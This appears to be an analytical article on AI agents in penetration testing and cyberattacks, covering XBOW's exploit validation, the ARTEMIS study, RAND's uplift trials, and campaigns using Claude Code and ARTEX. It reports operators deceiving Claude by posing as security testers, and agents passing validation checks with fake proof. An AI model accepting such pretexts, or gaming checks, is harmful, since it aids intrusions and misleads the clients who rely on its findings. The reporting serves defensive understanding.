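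Larger organisations can handle more findings. Mozilla reported 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, after work with Anthropic's Mythos model, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. AI-generated reports to the software company Elastic's bug bounty programme surged in the first half of 2026. Its analysts were already spending most of their time on reports they would close as informative or not applicable, so Elastic built an AI agent to reproduce the reports and pass on those that need human judgement. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that without validation, more AI-written claims produce "a larger queue".

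### Letting software prove the exploit

XBOW automates the checking of findings. According to de Moor, its software matched the best of five professional testers in an early trial on 104 practice challenges, taking 28 minutes where that tester took 40 hours. But these exercises had known answers, and the harder problem in a client's application is knowing whether a finding is real.

Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW found that asking a language model whether a flaw was real produced a very high share of false reports. XBOW therefore has the agent supply evidence and uses ordinary code to test it. To check whether an attacker can read private files, the testers put a random string in a file on the server. If the agent returns the string, it has read the file. For SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another for five, and a program sends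 both and times the responses. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, a program opens the page and checks whether the code runs.

The agents sometimes passed the check without finding a real flaw. One submitted a web address that contained the script itself as proof of cross-site scripting, which worked because the developers had forgotten to restrict the type of address. The developers could fix that, and random strings are hard to fake. For these kinds of flaws, replaying the exploit is probably at least as reliable as a tired consultant's check, so Ragan's rule that a human must check every finding seems too strict.

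Other flaws, such as the order numbers in the retailer's shop, are harder to confirm this way. Testers can plant a secret string in another customer's order, and XBOW found a flaw of this type in Redmine, a project management system, by planting strings by hand. But the method only works for flaws that expose information. The negative transfer in Bishop Fox's case study exposed no secret, and recognising it as theft required some idea of what a transfer is for. The AI did recognise it, but rated its severity Low. The consultant raised it to High, and changed the ratings of nine of the 12 AI findings in all.

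A working exploit also doesn't guarantee that the owner will care. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of home storage devices whose software deliberately lets the user read any file. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* shows the same problem in the company's record on HackerOne. Of nearly 1,060 reports, companies had resolved 130 and accepted another 303. They or XBOW's staff had closed 245 as informative or not applicable, 208 were duplicates, and most of the rest were awaiting a decision. Of the reports that were neither duplicates nor undecided, 36 per cent led to no action. Many of the informative reports described flaws that the programmes' rules excluded, so they weren't necessarily wrong. XBOW's staff had reviewed every report before sending it, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

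According to its documentation, XBOW now separates findings it has exploited from informational ones it can't definitively exploit, and labels the types of flaw for which its validation is still in preview. It also tests behind login pages, although Bishop Fox says on its service page that autonomous testing stops there. The client still has to decide what to do about the informational findings. That may be acceptable for a company with its own security staff, but a company without them is likely to get more from Bishop Fox's consultants.

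### Agents against professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of agents and human testers. Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours attacking a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They also tested six existing AI agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs other agents and a separate module checks their findings. Serious flaws and technically difficult attacks earned more points.

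One version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. A version that used only GPT-5 came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. The professionals were more accurate, with 69 valid submissions out of 71. In one false finding, an agent reported a successful login because the server had sent a normal response. The response actually led back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have noticed at once.

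The study's best-known cost figure is $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, compared with $60 for a professional, but it is for the version of ARTEMIS that placed seventh. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout or the people who checked the findings.

ARTEMIS also missed things that most of the professionals found. Eight of the ten took control of Windows machines through a graphical remote-control page, which the agent struggled to use. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers refused to load it. People and agents missed different flaws, which favours using both. Together the professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but none of them found more than 13, so an application that one expert has tested for ten hours may still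 have many flaws.

The comparison was short, the university's staff knew about it, and ten people are too few for firm statistics. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The study shows that agents can compete with professionals, but it doesn't test the arrangement Ragan recommends, because Lin and colleagues left out tools that work alongside a human.

Work from 2026 hasn't filled that gap. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent took over four of five machines in a practice network for about $28.50, but this result gives little information about false findings. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work for the testing company Ethiack, propose scoring agents by the valid flaws they report across repeated runs. A language model matches the reports to a list of known flaws,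 and each flaw counts once. Any report that matches nothing initially counts as false, but it may describe a real flaw that nobody had listed, so measuring how often the AI is wrong still requires experts to review unmatched reports from time to time.

### Where the experts will come from

Ragan's approach needs experts who can tell real flaws from ones that only look real, and people usually learn to do this through years of the simpler testing that Cosmos AI now does. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, a panel of three Bishop Fox employees and Matt Bryant, a former colleague now at OpenAI, worried that AI would remove the junior jobs where future experts learn. Ragan wasn't on the panel, and Bishop Fox's notes from it, *Live From DEF CON at RedTail* (2026), include no figures for jobs lost.

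The panel suggested recruiting network engineers, system administrators and other people who already understand infrastructure. One panellist, John Untz, came to security from military ground radio. This approach would help with recruitment, but a network engineer would still need somewhere to learn to attack applications. Checking an AI's candidate findings could be part of the training, since a beginner would see many more flaws in a month than a junior tester used to. It would be less useful for learning to find flaws the AI misses, such as the four serious ones that Bishop Fox's consultant found by hand.

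## How much AI speeds up attackers and defenders

Bishop Fox's testers and the attackers they imitate can use the same models. If AI makes testers faster, as Ragan argues, it presumably makes attackers faster too, and a client would want to know which side gains more.

"Faster" can mean four things. AI may reduce the time a task takes, let one person work on many targets at once, or reduce the skill a task requires. It may also shorten the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and the first working exploit, which is the time defenders have to install the fix. One effect can occur without the others. A program that attacks 200 companies in parallel may be slower at each one than an expert, and a tool that halves an expert's working time may be useless to a beginner.

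### The Dark Reading panel's forecasts

Ragan spoke on a Dark Reading panel in March 2025 with Caleb Sima of the Cloud Security Alliance, Stephen Thoemmes of Snyk and Erich Kron of KnowBe4. According to Bishop Fox's summary, he said that 2025 would be the year of agentic AI. He warned that attackers would exploit companies' agents through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. He also called AI a "superpower" that lets security teams do more with less, which is mainly a claim about how long each task takes.

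Sima's forecast was about the number of targets. He thought attackers were in a "quiet period" while they worked out how to use AI at scale, and that it would end within a year. According to the summary, the panel as a whole also predicted that AI will soon enable junior attackers to find zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't know about. The summary contains no figures for either attackers or defenders. Its attributions may not be exact, because Kron appears as "Eric Kruse" in one place.

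Ragan was right about agents. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). But the group ran its own agent instead of hijacking someone else's, so the case doesn't test his forecast about indirect prompt injection. The operators deceived Claude directly by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences.

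The espionage campaign came six months after the panel, within the one-year window Sima predicted. The wider increase in AI-assisted attacks took longer. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September 2026, about 18 months after the panel. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. Sima's timing was therefore about right for a well-funded state group but too early for most other attackers. Neither warning gives the number of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear.

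### Time per task and number of targets

The 2025 espionage campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At ten minutes of attention for every four hours of AI work, one operator could in principle supervise 24 such attacks at once. Anthropic doesn't say how long a human team would have needed, so the example shows that AI saved labour, but not necessarily that it made the attack faster.

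Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results, much as Bishop Fox's consultants check Cosmos AI's.

By late 2026 attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. They adopted ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, within weeks of its release in July, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The operator sets a goal, and the software divides it into steps, runs the tools and chooses what to do next. Microsoft said a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX in a campaign that tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases the attackers went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under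 three hours. They had taken over application identities belonging to the software supplier ConnectWise, which probably explains some of that speed.

The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to another campaign, against more than 200 organisations, in which the attackers planted malware at nine. A success rate below 5 per cent would ruin a testing firm, but it can suit an attacker who spends little on each attempt. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also says that these tools change the pace of attacks but not the techniques.

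GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but this did little to limit its spread. Of the 8,427 publicly exposed ARTEX control panels counted between June and late November, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The count includes panels run by researchers and authorised testers as well as attackers.

There is less evidence on time per task, because few sources give the time the same work takes without AI. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent found and exploited an SQL injection flaw in 90 minutes, without instructions from the attacker on how to do the reconnaissance. That is fast, but a good human tester might find an easy flaw of this kind in an afternoon.

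On the August 2026 DEF CON panel, Matt Bryant of OpenAI said that breaking in was never the hard part for a skilled operator, and that AI saves the most time on the reconnaissance that follows. An intruder used to trace by hand which of a hundred codebases led to the production database. Now they can ask a model in plain English, which cuts the work from hours to minutes, according to Bishop Fox's notes. This is one expert's impression of his own work, but the task is a familiar one, and an authorised tester saves the same time.

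### Whether beginners can now do it

The best evidence on skill comes from two studies by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave a set of hacking exercises to 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the control groups worked without AI. The exercises included three complete attacks, each a chain of steps.

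AI made no statistically significant difference to most results. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40 per cent of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

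Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. The models may have taught them the basics or encouraged them to keep going. In contest results that the training company Hack The Box published in 2026, by contrast, experienced teams gained most from AI agents and less-skilled teams did worse with them, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The contest compared 120 teams using AI with 958 human-only teams, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, so RAND's randomised design is stronger.

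RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote simple prompts containing no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding. By April 2026 the agents could solve every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People with a chatbot had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

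The change is large, but the follow-up also used newer models, which could run commands themselves instead of advising a person who had to carry out each step. It had no control group, and one model saved time and money by building on what another had left on the target. These caveats don't undermine the main result that someone who can install Claude Code can now complete attacks that technically trained people could not a few months earlier.

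Nobody was watching the targets for intruders or trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders, and that attack-only exercises leave out whatever defenders gain from AI. They think it is reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

The Dark Reading panel went further and predicted that junior attackers would find unknown flaws. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that 93 per cent of models failed to develop a working exploit in Forescout's 2025 tests. In 2026, half of the models produced a simple exploit unaided, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also produced a harder one. The NCSC announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, which had no planted flaw, according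 to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Finding unknown flaws clearly takes less skill than it used to, although professionals ran these tests.

Criminal cases suggest the same trend. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, and concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The undergraduates may already have been very good hackers, which would make the case weaker evidence. Still, the panel's forecast looks much more plausible at the end of 2026 than it did after RAND's first trial.

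On the DEF CON panel, Billy Giles of Bishop Fox argued that lowering the skill bar doesn't lower the "crime bar", because the person doing the damage was already willing to do it. He said that attackers mostly use AI as defenders do, to write code faster. The data partly support him. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3 per cent had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

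However, Anthropic also found that attackers no longer need to be among the most sophisticated to work across every stage of an attack. Some people must have been willing to commit these crimes but lacked the skill, and easier tools remove that obstacle. The number of successful criminals could therefore rise even if Giles is right that AI doesn't make anyone more willing.

### From disclosure to a working exploit

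Bryant also said that the time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit is shrinking rapidly, while many companies still wait days for a review board to approve a patch. The notes give no figures, but the speedup is plausible because a language model can find a flaw in minutes by comparing the code before and after a patch, and agents can now write some exploits.

Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw and releases the patch on the same day. If attackers need *E* days to produce an exploit and a company needs *P* days to install the patch, the company is exposed for *P* − *E* days, or not at all if it patches first. In an invented example, attackers need 10 days and the company needs 14, so it is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the exposure rises to 13 days, and the company must patch within 5 days to bring it back to 4.

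Attackers already need only one day to produce an exploit, so an instant exploit would add just one day to the company's exposure. The time it takes to patch now matters far more than further improvement in the attackers' models. After the December result, the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. Faster patching doesn't help with a flaw that attackers find before the vendor does, because there is no patch to install.

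### Who gains more

Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, thinks attackers gain much more from AI than defenders do. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) argues that only computing power and creativity limit how quickly attackers adopt AI, and that they can simply try again when an attack fails. An attacker still wins if only three of a thousand automated attacks succeed. Defenders need approval from people responsible for compliance, purchasing and keeping systems running, and a bad patch can stop the payroll. A large company wouldn't dare let an agent rewrite its firewall rules, even though an attacker can use the same agent freely in the company's network.

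Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, adds a technical reason. An automated system can learn from whether an exploit works or fails, but defensive measures often have no clear sign of success. Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Someone has to weigh each action on a live system and take responsibility if it goes wrong.

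Penetration testing is a partial exception. It is defensive work, but testers, like attackers, can tell clearly whether an exploit worked, which is why XBOW can automate some of its validation. Penetration testers like Ragan can therefore adopt AI more easily than the people who must fix the flaws they find, and faster testing may give those people more work.

Still, defenders can test continuously and patch first. They have the source code and valid logins, and they don't need to avoid detection. If the retailer finds the flaw in its order pages first, it only has to fix its own site. A firewall vendor's patch is harder to deliver safely, because attackers can study it to find the flaw while thousands of customers still have to install it. Continuous testing therefore helps most with software that a company writes and runs itself, which is the kind Cosmos AI tests.

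Defenders have already found and fixed flaws on a large scale. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attack tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

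Patching quickly also carries risks. Johnson writes that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have contributed to outages in the United States, which is what Ellis's committees fear. Both sides can now find flaws much faster, but attackers can use a flaw at once while defenders still have to repair it safely. For now, that probably favours attackers, especially against organisations that were already slow to patch.

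Ragan has not published a figure for how much AI speeds up either side. His claim about testing more applications for the same money comes closest, but it doesn't cover attackers. A fair measurement would give both sides the same models and systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes the first study of autonomous agents in contests where teams attack each other while defending identical systems and keeping them running. Such contests still leave out the approvals that Ellis complains about.

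The balance will also differ between organisations. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* warns that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up because they lack resources. A software company that can fix its own code the same afternoon may well benefit from AI overall, but a hospital that depends on a machine the manufacturer no longer patches gains much less from learning about another flaw in it.
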